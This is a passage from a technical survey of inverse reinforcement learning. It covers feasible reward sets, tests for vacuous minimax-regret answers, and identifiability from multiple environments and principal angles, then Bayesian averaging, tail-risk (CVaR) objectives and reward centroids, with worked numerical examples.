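The basic limits leave open whether the subsidy has any effect. The profit limits determine the direction of all three effects. They also rule out a scrap value of zero, which researchers often assume for convenience.

Assuming a constant scrap value reduces the set of possible payoffs from two dimensions to one. But the width of the interval for the probability of being active only falls from 0.089 to 0.081, because the restriction barely changes the extreme cases. The size of a feasible set is therefore a poor guide to how informative it is for a particular question.

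Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues also apply the method to real data on 64 Colombian knitwear producers between 1981 and 1991. In an earlier study of exporters, Das, Roberts and Tybout compared three export subsidies under strict assumptions, including a scrap value of zero. They found that subsidising export revenue raised exports most per peso, followed by subsidising fixed costs and then entry costs. The table gives the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy under weaker assumptions.

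| Subsidy | Basic limits | Plus profit limits | Plus constant scrap value | 90% confidence interval with all restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.13 | 15.13 | 15.13 | 13.54 to 18.02 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.63 to 17.12 | 11.73 to 13.34 | 11.92 to 12.61 | 11.01 to 13.67 |
| 25% of entry costs | 6.06 to 13.19 | 7.86 to 12.87 | 8.88 to 9.36 | 4.96 to 13.58 |

The data determine the effect of the revenue subsidy without further restrictions, and with the profit limits it ranks above the subsidies for fixed costs and entry costs. Ranking the fixed-cost subsidy above the entry subsidy also requires assuming a constant scrap value. This restriction made little difference in the constructed example, but here it narrows the interval for the entry subsidy from 5.01 to 0.48. Without it, firms with low export revenue might receive the most for leaving. An entry subsidy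 would then draw those firms in and out of exporting while more productive firms stayed, and it would bring in more revenue per peso.

The last column also includes the uncertainty that comes from having only 64 firms. For the entry subsidy, the confidence interval is 8.62 wide with all the restrictions and 8.25 without the constant scrap value. Assuming a constant scrap value removes most of the ambiguity about payoffs but doesn't narrow the interval, because the small sample is then the main source of uncertainty.

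### A test for a vacuous answer

An analyst who has computed a minimax regret policy can check whether the answer is uninformative by repeating the calculation a few times.

1. **Remove the evidence.** Drop the constraints that come from the demonstrator's behaviour, keep the limits on the reward, and compute the minimax regret again.
2. **Compare the decisions.** Take the policy from the run without the evidence and compute its worst-case regret over the feasible set. If this is no higher than the minimax regret with the evidence, the demonstrator's behaviour hasn't improved the decision.
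3. **Vary the limits.** Repeat both runs with larger, smaller and differently shaped limits on the reward.

| Regret without the evidence | Regret with the evidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Equally high | The answer is vacuous |
| High | Much lower | The behaviour is informative, if this holds for other reasonable limits |
| Low | Low | The limits on the reward settle the choice |

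The last case is easy to mistake for success. Suppose the analyst has assumed that left gives at least 1 more reward than right and that A and B differ by less than 1. Then left is best in the target environment whatever the demonstrator did.

The soft-optimal demonstrator that goes left with probability 0.8 shows why the second step is necessary. Its behaviour fixes $y+z$ at 1.39. If all four rewards must lie between $-b$ and $b$, with $b$ at least 0.35, this evidence lowers the minimax regret in the target environment from $2b$ to $2b-0.69$.

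| Limit $b$ | Regret without the evidence | Regret with the evidence | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 35% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.31 | 17% |
| 10 | 20 | 19.31 | 3% |

The recommendation is a coin toss in every run, so the demonstration improves the guarantee without changing the decision. The improvement seems large under the tightest limit, but the share removed depends so heavily on the limit $b$ that an analyst who can't justify a value for $b$ shouldn't rely on that share.

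For an optimal demonstrator, only the shape of the box affects the choice of policy, so the analyst has to vary the shape. Suppose the rewards for A and B must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and those for left and right between −1 and 1. For the demonstrator who always goes left, the minimax regret in the target environment is then 1.5 without the demonstration and 1.2 with it, and the best policy goes left with probability 0.6. If the two ranges are swapped, the regrets are the same, but the best policy goes right with probability 0.6. The evidence now passes the first two steps in both cases, but which direction the agent should favor depends on whether the analyst thinks the demonstrator cares more about its actions or about where it ends up.

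The test also works for maximin return, with guaranteed returns in place of regrets.

In large problems, the analyst can apply the test to pairs of policies, as in Rob-ReL, where the calculation stays convex. If the range for the difference in return is the same with and without the evidence, the evidence doesn't help compare the two policies. If the range with the evidence excludes zero, the same policy is better under every feasible reward.

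When a neural network searches for the worst reward, the gap between the two regrets may reflect only how well each search went. Every reward that is possible with the evidence is also possible without it, so the true regret can't be lower without the evidence. If the computed regret is lower without it, at least one of the calculations has failed.

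## Narrowing the set with further evidence

An analyst whose worst-case answer is vacuous needs more evidence, and some kinds help much more than others. In the example with Start, A and B, observing more visits to Start in the original environment doesn't help, but observing a demonstrator with the same reward in a different environment can settle the choice. Assumptions about the form of the reward can also settle it without new data, but they may exclude the true reward.

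### Intersecting feasible sets

Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators have the same reward $r$ but act under different dynamics. Each policy gives its own feasible set, and the true reward lies in both. In environment $i$, the feasible set consists of $r$ plus any averaged shaping term for that environment. If $\mathcal U_i$ is the space of these terms, the rewards that fit both policies are

$$r+(\mathcal U_1\cap\mathcal U_2).$$

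A change to the reward stays possible only if it is invisible in both environments. Constant shifts always are.

In the example, the original environment fixes $y+z$ at $\log 4$, where $y=x_{\text{left}}-x_{\text{right}}$ and $z=x_A-x_B$ as before. If the demonstrator goes left with probability 0.2 in the target environment, where left beats right by $y-z$, then $y-z=-\log 4$. Together the two equations give $y=0$ and $z=1.39$, so the demonstrator cares about being in A, with $v(A)-v(B)=2.77$, and not about going left.

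The evidence still leaves two constants undetermined, one added to both rewards at Start and the other added to every reward in A and B. Neither affects behaviour in any environment where the agent leaves Start after one step and never returns.

The free directions matter if the agent can stay at Start. Suppose left keeps the agent there, right leads to A, and both actions give reward $c$. Without entropy bonuses, staying forever earns $2c$ and going to A earns $c+x_A$, so the better choice depends on whether $c$ exceeds $x_A$. Watching the demonstrator in this third environment would determine $c-x_A$ and leave only the constant shift free.

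Strictly optimal demonstrators reveal less. If one goes left in the original environment and right in the target environment, then $y+z\ge 0$ and $y-z\le 0$, so we know only that $z\ge |y|$. In an environment where both actions lead to A or B with equal probability, the better action depends on the sign of $y$, which is still unknown.

### Two discount factors or two sets of dynamics

Cao and colleagues prove a general result for soft-optimal demonstrators. Their single-environment theorem gives a formula for the reward in terms of each policy and an unknown value function. Setting the two formulas equal gives

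$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=v_2(s)-v_1(s)+\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s')-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s').$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, these are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if two potentials, one for each environment, can produce the same shaping term only when at least one of them is constant. For such a pair, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is determined up to an added constant.

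One policy can never rule out soft optimality, but two policies can show that the demonstrators aren't both soft-optimal for the same reward. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves, fitting one reward to two policies means solving 400 equations in 200 unknowns, so most pairs of policies fit no common reward.

The two environments can have the same dynamics and differ only in the discount factor, because a more patient demonstrator gives more weight to where an action leads. In the example, raising the discount factor to 0.6 changes the advantage of left from $y+z$ to $y+1.5z$. A demonstrator who cares only about A now goes left with probability 0.89, while one who cares only about the action still goes left with probability 0.8.

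All these results assume that the demonstrator adapts its policy to each environment. If someone swaps the destinations of left and right and the demonstrator doesn't notice, it still goes left with probability 0.8. The analyst would then conclude that $z=0$ and that the demonstrator likes going left for its own sake, even if it only wants to reach A.

### Counting the directions that stay free

The definition of Cao and colleagues is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix:

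$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

Here $T^i_a$ holds the transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The left $n$ columns span $\mathcal U_1$ and the right $n$ columns span $\mathcal U_2$, and each space has $n$ dimensions. If the two spaces share only the constant rewards, their combined span has $2n-1$ dimensions. In general, the number of directions that stay free is $2n$ minus the matrix's rank. The matrix for the original and target environments in the example has six columns and rank 4, which leaves the two directions found above.

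When only the discount factor differs, the condition simplifies to requiring that the matrices $T_{a_1}-T_{a_2},\dots,T_{a_1}-T_{a_k}$, stacked on top of each other, have rank $n-1$. This fails if the agent's action never affects the expected value of some non-constant function of the next state.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward up to a constant. For example, if a farmer's planting can't change the weather, whether she loves or hates sunshine doesn't affect what she plants.

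A pessimist can often tolerate such gaps. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with two demonstrators leads to the right soft-optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching a demonstrator there wouldn't narrow the set of possible rewards further. Equivalently, the shaping spaces satisfy $\mathcal U_1\cap\mathcal U_2\subseteq\mathcal U_3$. An analyst can check this condition before acting, since it depends only on the dynamics and discount factors.

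They tested this in a 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. Observing firms under two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, so the reward could still vary in 248 directions. The recovered reward still correctly predicted behaviour at a much higher volatility. In a grid with random wind, observing four demonstrators facing different wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution, although the reward remained unidentified.

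### Why the rank is not enough with finite data

Even when the rank condition holds, a second environment can be more or less useful. Suppose the second environment is the partial swap considered earlier, where each action leads to the other state with probability $e$ and left beats right by $y+(1-2e)z$. For any $e$ above zero, comparing this with $y+z$ determines $z$, and the matrix has rank 4, as it does for the full swap. But if $e$ is 0.1, a demonstrator who cares only about A goes left with probability 0.75, and one who cares only about the action does so with probability 0.8, so it takes many observations to tell them apart.

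*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme case with two states, where the true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and a tiny effect in the other. The rank condition holds, yet the reversed reward, which penalises the second state, makes one demonstrator exactly optimal and the other nearly optimal. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, optimising the reversed reward drives it away from that state, even though the demonstrators prefer it.

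The principal angles between $\mathcal U_1$ and $\mathcal U_2$ measure how different two environments are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Both spaces contain the constant rewards, so the first angle is always zero. The second is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

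In the example, two angles are zero because two directions stay free. The table shows the third angle and the standard error of the estimated advantage of left in the target environment, after 100 observations in each of the two environments. The demonstrator cares only about A, so the true advantage is −1.39.

| Chance $e$ of reaching the other state | Angle | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full swap) | 90° | 0.25 |
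| 0.5 | 45° | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 18.4° | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 6.3° | 3.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 35 |

With $e=0.1$, the analyst can't tell which action is better in the target environment and would need about 170 times as many observations to match the precision of the full swap.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a bound. Suppose each of two demonstrators has a regret of at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the recovered reward, counting entropy bonuses. Optimising that reward then gives a regret under the true reward, in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, of at most

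$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Geometrically, each demonstrator confines the recovered reward to a band around its feasible set. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region, and two that are almost parallel overlap in a long one. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

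The guarantee is weak in practice because its constants can be very large. For entropy bonuses, the bound contains the factor $\exp(2R/((1-\gamma)\lambda))$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R=1$, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open how much they can be improved. Their experiments still support the role of the angle. They recovered rewards from two demonstrators in a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the recovered rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions' effects were swapped.

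Small errors in estimated dynamics can also raise the rank of the matrix, so that a pair of environments passes the test when it should fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore check the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from failing the test. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one and this value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, the true matrix also passes. With four actions ($k=4$), a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

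### One demonstrator and slightly changed dynamics

Often the analyst has only one demonstrator and wants to use the reward in a slightly different environment. An exact guarantee is impossible in this case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the recovered reward gives the right policy under all dynamics close to the original ones, and under any safety limits, only if it is known up to a constant. In the example, even a small chance of staying at Start makes the payments there matter.

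An approximate guarantee is possible if the rewards are bounded. The 2024 paper bounds the regret in the new environment by

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and $D$ is the greatest distance between two allowed rewards. Here a small angle is good, because the analyst wants the new environment to have nearly the same ambiguity as the old one. The angle shrinks at least in proportion to the change in the dynamics, so the second term shrinks with the square of the change.

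The example has the same pattern. Suppose the demonstrator's true reward is $r_{\text{A}}$ but the engineer optimises $r_{\text{left}}$. If each action leads to the other state with probability 0.1, the resulting policy loses 0.0065, counting entropy bonuses. Doubling that probability to 0.2 raises the loss to 0.027, about four times as much, and a full swap raises it to 0.83. These losses are small only because $r_{\text{A}}$ and $r_{\text{left}}$ are close together. Without a limit on $D$, even a slight change in the dynamics could cause a loss of any size.

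### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while a simulator's friction or the position of an obstacle is easy to change. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration from a finite list. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the weights, and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known temperature.

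For each environment $P$, a matrix $H_P$ measures how strongly the soft-optimal policy there responds to a change in the weights. A direction that leaves the policy unchanged has zero information. Adding up the matrices for the environments observed so far gives the accumulated information $H_k$. The information gain of an environment is

$$g_k(P)=\max_u\frac{u^{\top}H_Pu}{u^{\top}H_ku},$$

where $u$ ranges over the directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. The gain is large if $P$ is informative about something that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. An analyst who has watched the demonstrator only in the original environment of the example would pick the swapped one next, because it is informative about $y-z$ and the original is not.

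The matrices depend on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so the algorithm first cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest estimated gain, observes the demonstrator there and updates the estimate.

Villin and colleagues measure the transfer error as the largest regret from optimising the recovered reward in any environment on the list. After $n$ rounds this error is $\tilde{\mathcal O}(1/n)$, so doubling the number of rounds halves the bound, up to logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects how long the first phase takes but not this rate. The proof requires the first phase to use at most half the rounds.

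For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term. This term grows with the square of the limit on the weights and with how much the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. It is a bias that more demonstrations can't reduce.

One experiment used a list of 100 random mazes, each with up to three reachable goals. Choosing mazes by information gain from the start, without the cycling phase, reached the same worst-case regret after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The proof doesn't cover this version. The version with the cycling phase matched it after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. In such a maze, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random if the layout is open, which shows that the cells it can reach are equally good.

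Villin and colleagues also generated random environments and, after 100 demonstrations, tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. When the ten training environments differed unevenly, worst-case regret was 0.126 for choosing by information gain from the start and 0.136 for doing so after a cycling phase. It was 0.196 for cycling throughout and 0.244 for staying in a single environment. When the training environments were equivalent, the choice made little difference. The demonstrators were all simulated and exactly soft-optimal. If a real demonstrator is not exactly soft-optimal, the guarantees gain an error term proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

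### Several imperfect demonstrators

The analyst may instead have several demonstrators in the same environment, none of them optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, 2026) assume an upper limit $\epsilon_j$ on the regret of each demonstrator $j$ and keep the rewards that satisfy every limit. They measure returns per step and require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Each demonstrator adds one linear inequality, so a linear program can search the remaining rewards.

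A further demonstrator never enlarges the set. It shrinks the set for certain if

$$\epsilon'<\frac{\alpha}{N},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is its regret limit, $\alpha$ is the share of its visits to state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and $N$ is the number of pairs they did visit. To see why, spread the reward evenly over the $N$ old pairs. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one loses $\alpha/N$, which exceeds its limit. The new inequality therefore excludes a reward that was possible before.

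Kim and colleagues also ask how close the remaining set comes to the feasible set of the optimal policy, which nobody has demonstrated. They look for the largest regret that policy has under any remaining reward. This regret is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and has low regret limits. It can also be small when every demonstrator is poor. Suppose a demonstrator has a regret limit of 0.10 and a regret of 0.09 under some correct reward. If the optimal policy's regret under a wrong reward is more than 0.01, and the demonstrator's regret is more than 0.09 higher, then the demonstrator exceeds its limit and the analyst can exclude that reward. If the demonstrators together rule out every reward under which the optimal policy's regret is more than 0.01, its regret is at most 0.01 under all the rewards that remain.

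In a test on a grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the regret of the optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled data, regret fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

The method depends on the regret limits. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high values and lowering them while checking performance on held-out data. A pessimist can't rely on limits chosen this way, because a limit set too low may exclude the true reward. The constant reward also satisfies these inequalities, however many there are. Knowing that one demonstrator outperforms another by a certain amount would exclude it.

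In the example, observing more demonstrators in the original environment doesn't settle the choice in the target environment. Suppose one demonstrator always goes left and is optimal, and another always goes right and loses at most 0.1. Together they show that $y+z$ lies between 0 and 0.1. With all four rewards between −1 and 1, the analyst still can't exclude $y=2$ with $z=-2$, or $y=-2$ with $z=2$, so the minimax regret in the target environment is still 2. Comparing good and bad policies in the original environment can't reveal potential shaping.

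### Restricting the form of the reward

Some assumptions about the reward remove the need for evidence from a second environment. If the reward depends only on the state, one soft-optimal demonstrator is enough to identify it up to a constant, provided the rank condition given above for two discount factors holds. The assumption rules out any reward for an action itself, which is why it made "right" the best action in the target environment.

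But if the true reward is $r_{\text{left}}$, the analyst computes a worst-case regret of zero for going right and actually loses 1.39. The probability of 0.8 does not reveal the error, but the analyst could test the assumption in a second environment. If the assumption holds, the demonstrator will go left with probability 0.2 after the swap.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features can remove even more ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that one demonstrator is enough to identify the reward exactly if the features can't reproduce potential shaping. In the investment model of Rolland and colleagues, the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, existing capital and new investment. Using these three features removes the 248 free directions, so two demonstrators determine the reward exactly. In the example, a single feature for being in A is enough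 to identify the reward, but adding a feature for going left brings the ambiguity back, because a higher weight on one can offset a lower weight on the other.

If a feature is missing, there may be no weighted sum of the remaining features that explains the policy. The feasible set is then empty, so the analyst learns that something is wrong, whereas a method that only looks for the best fit still returns the reward under which the demonstrator has the least regret. If the remaining features can reproduce the effect of the missing one, the fit is perfect and the error appears only when the environment changes.

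A third assumption is that the reward stays the same throughout a task with a fixed number of steps. Cao and colleagues prove that if the analyst also knows the reward at the end, changes in the policy as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. The agent's last choice depends only on the immediate reward and the known final reward, while earlier choices also depend on rewards at later steps. For deterministic dynamics, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every state within $d$ steps, and has at least $d+1$ steps. If the agent's preferences change near the deadline, this method may attribute the resulting change in behavior to the value of future states.

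These results also assume that the demonstrator is free to choose any policy. In the 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a demonstrator with a temperature of 1 and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. The demonstrator would take the second action 88 per cent of the time, but a safety rule limits this to 75 per cent. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of 1.10 and excludes the true difference of 2, while one who does know can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

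## Averaging over the set instead of taking the worst case

In a worst-case decision, the most damaging reward in the feasible set determines the policy, however implausible that reward is. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) argues that this makes agents too cautious for many tasks. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner has little to lose by crossing an unfamiliar floor pattern. Even where mistakes are dangerous, considering only rare disasters can lead to absurd behaviour, such as a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. The main alternative is to weight each reward and choose the policy with the lowest weighted average regret.

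### Weights from Bayes' theorem

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior distribution $P(r)$ over rewards and updates it on the demonstrator's recorded choices $D$:

$$P(r\mid D)\ \propto\ P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp(Q^*_r(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_b\exp(Q^*_r(s,b)/\lambda)}.$$

The product is the probability of the recorded choices if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. An algorithm samples rewards from this distribution by repeatedly proposing a small change to the current reward and accepting it more readily if the new reward explains the choices better. Each proposal requires solving a planning problem, which makes the method slow in complex environments. According to *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the method's advantages include working with fragments of demonstrations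 and with imperfect demonstrators.

The data can't change the relative weights of rewards that predict the same behaviour. In the example with Start, A and B, observations at Start can't distinguish liking left from liking A, however many there are, so the prior alone determines their relative weights. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a uniform prior but notes that other priors can add knowledge about the task or the demonstrator.

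*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) instead puts a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. The method calculates how much each plausible policy would lose under each candidate reward, uses these losses to weight the rewards, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

### Why one average reward is enough

Let $w(r)$ be the weights, adding up to 1. The average regret of a policy $\pi$ in the target environment is

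$$\sum_r w(r)\Big[\max_{\pi'}J^{\pi'}(r)-J^{\pi}(r)\Big]=\sum_r w(r)\max_{\pi'}J^{\pi'}(r)-\sum_r w(r)J^{\pi}(r).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it can't affect the choice. In the second term, the return is linear in the reward, so the average of the returns is the return under the average reward $\bar r=\sum_r w(r)\,r$. Minimising average regret therefore means finding the best policy for $\bar r$. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli prove this for any target dynamics and discount factor, and when the policy must respect a cost limit. An ordinary planning algorithm then replaces the hard search for the worst reward.

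Suppose the analyst gives $r_{\text{left}}$ a weight of 0.6 and $r_{\text{A}}$ a weight of 0.4. The average reward is 0.83 for going left and 0.55 for each step in A. In the target environment, going left is worth 0.83 and going right is worth 0.55, so the agent always goes left. With the weights reversed, it would always go right. Averaging never requires the agent to randomize, because any single reward has an optimal policy that takes one action in each state.

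The average and the worst case agree if some policy has zero average regret. Regret is never negative, so such a policy has zero regret under every reward with positive weight. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this argument to show that if the average regret can reach zero in every environment on a list, the average reward leads to the right policy in all of them.

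The average must be finite, so weighting the rewards equally requires a limit on them, as minimax regret does. Scale also matters, because multiplying a reward by ten makes it count ten times as much in the average. Brown and colleagues rescale each sampled vector of feature weights to length 1, which is one convention among many.

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports another objection, that the optimal policy for the average reward may be inconsistent with what the demonstrator did. This can happen because a Bayesian posterior gives some weight to rewards that explain the behaviour poorly. The proposed remedy is to use the single most probable reward. However, if the prior is uniform and the policy is known exactly, all feasible rewards within the prior's limits are equally probable, so the remedy doesn't choose between them. Averaging only over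 the feasible set avoids the objection. The set is convex for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, so the average reward is also feasible.

### Between the average and the worst case

An average can hide a small chance of disaster. Brown and colleagues therefore combine it with a measure of tail risk, the conditional value at risk. For a level $\alpha$ of 0.95, this is the average result over the worst 5 per cent of cases, weighted by probability. Their method chooses the policy that maximises

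$$\omega\,\mathbb E[\psi(\pi,r)]+(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[\psi(\pi,r)],$$

where $\psi$ is either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's. Setting $\omega=1$ gives the plain average. Setting $\omega=0$ gives pure tail risk, which approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

A simpler measure, value at risk, uses only the threshold at which the worst 5 per cent of results begins. It ignores how bad the results beyond that threshold are, and finding the best policy for it is NP-hard. With a finite sample of rewards, the best policy for conditional value at risk can be found by solving a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved one for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the rewards.

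One of their tests has no demonstrator, only a prior over costs. A machine ages through four states, and at each step its owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but the chance that it is very expensive grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled rewards and $\alpha=0.99$, the policy optimized for average reward never replaces parts. The policy optimized only for tail risk sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always in the fourth.

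In another test, a demonstrator crosses only the white cells of a grid, and the agent must decide whether to take a shortcut through red cells. The policy for the average reward takes the shortcut. The policy that minimises tail risk relative to the demonstrator avoids red cells entirely, because the demonstrator never entered one. The policy that minimises tail risk in the return itself crosses one red cell, because it also guards against rewards under which white cells carry a large penalty and red cells only a slightly larger one.

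*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to policies trained by gradient steps. According to the paper, the comparison with the demonstrator leads the agent to imitate the demonstrator where the reward is very uncertain and to try to do better where the evidence is clear.

The same thing happens in the example. Let $\Delta=v(A)-v(B)$ again be the difference in value between A and B, and suppose $\Delta$ is equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10. In the target environment, always going left earns 0.28 more on average than copying the demonstrator, but 1.62 less on average in the worst 5 per cent of cases. With $\alpha=0.95$, the agent copies the demonstrator if $\omega$ is below 0.85 and always goes left if it is higher.

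Brown and colleagues stress that their method doesn't guarantee safety. It protects against the uncertainty expressed in the distribution, so it offers little protection if the distribution assigns almost no probability to the true reward.

### Why a uniform box favours some policies

Without other information, an analyst might give equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice makes some policies more likely than others before any demonstration is observed. In their example, an agent in the first of two states can stay there or move to the second. The second state also has two actions, but both keep the agent there. There are therefore four deterministic policies, and a uniform prior over them would give each a probability of 1/4.

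If the discount factor is close to 1, staying in the first state is best only if its reward is higher than the rewards for both actions in the second. This has probability 1/3 when the three rewards are drawn independently from the same range. Each of the two policies that stay is therefore optimal with probability 1/6, and each of the two that move with probability 1/3. Moving is more likely to be optimal over the box because the second state offers the better of two rewards.

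For soft-optimal demonstrators, the bias appears even with one state and two actions. The feasible set, measured by the range of possible rewards for the second action, has length 2 if the demonstrator takes both actions equally often. The length is only 1.31 if it takes them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, because a larger gap between the two rewards leaves less room for both to fit in the box.

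Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by limiting values and advantages instead of rewards. Each feasible reward for an optimal demonstrator corresponds to a value function $V$ and a set of penalties $c$ on the actions it avoids, so the limits become

$$|V(s)|\le C_1k_{\pi},\qquad 0\le c(s,a)\le C_2,\qquad k_{\pi}=|\det(I-\gamma T_{\pi})|^{-1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of states. Converting values and penalties into rewards stretches volumes by $|\det(I-\gamma T_{\pi})|$, which differs between policies. The factor $k_{\pi}$ cancels this stretching, so every policy that takes one action per state gets the same volume of rewards. Soft-optimal demonstrators need no such factor, because the stretching is the same for every policy. In that case, $C_2$ only has to be large enough to allow the advantages that the policy implies.

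The correction applies to the environment in which the demonstrator acted. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the corrected prior favours one policy over another in a second environment.

Treating policies equally also doesn't determine the average reward. If all four rewards lie between −1 and 1, "always left" and "always right" have equal volumes by symmetry. When an optimal demonstrator always goes left, the average reward over this box attributes that choice equally to liking left and liking A, so the two actions tie in the target environment. Limits on values and penalties also treat the two policies equally, but going left is better under their average reward. More generally, an analyst can rescale the box's weights so that every policy has the same total weight, without changing the average reward for any observed policy. The recommendation depends on centring the values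 of all states on zero.

### The reward centroid

Under the new limits, Lazzati and Metelli obtain simple formulas for the centroid (the average point) of the feasible set, up to scaling and a constant shift.

| Behaviour model | Average reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Optimal, one action per state | 1 if the demonstrator takes $a$, 0 if it doesn't, and $1/k$ in states it never visits, where $k$ is the number of actions |
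| Soft-optimal | $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\max_{a'}\log\pi(a'\mid s)$ |

The last two formulas assume that the demonstrator can reach every state. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, each feasible reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus an averaged shaping term built from the free values $v(s)$. The limits let each $v(s)$ range from $-C_1$ to $C_1$, so $v(s)$ and the shaping term both average to zero, and dividing by $\lambda$ leaves $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For an optimal demonstrator, the values also average to zero, and each avoided action has an average penalty of $C_2/2$. Rescaling gives a reward of 1 to the actions the demonstrator takes and 0 to those it avoids.

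None of the three formulas depends on the dynamics, so the analyst needs only recordings of the demonstrator. For an optimal demonstrator, seeing each state it visits once is enough. If it visits 100 states and the rarest appears in a tenth of the recordings, about 76 recordings recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence, provided each recording has at least as many steps as the environment has states. Soft-optimal demonstrators require estimating logarithms of small probabilities, which is much harder. With 100 states, four actions, a minimum probability of 0.05 and an error of 0.1, the corresponding bound is about 34 million recordings, though fewer may be enough in practice.

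In the original environment, planning with the centroid gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward if the behaviour model is correct. To test planning in a different environment, Lazzati and Metelli used a 10 by 10 grid in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the target environment, the directions were reversed, so the action "left" moved the agent right. One demonstrator had moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the states the demonstrator had visited, the centroid's optimal policy tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions, even though they now had opposite effects. It closely resembled a policy designed to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. Stochastic demonstrators gave similar results.

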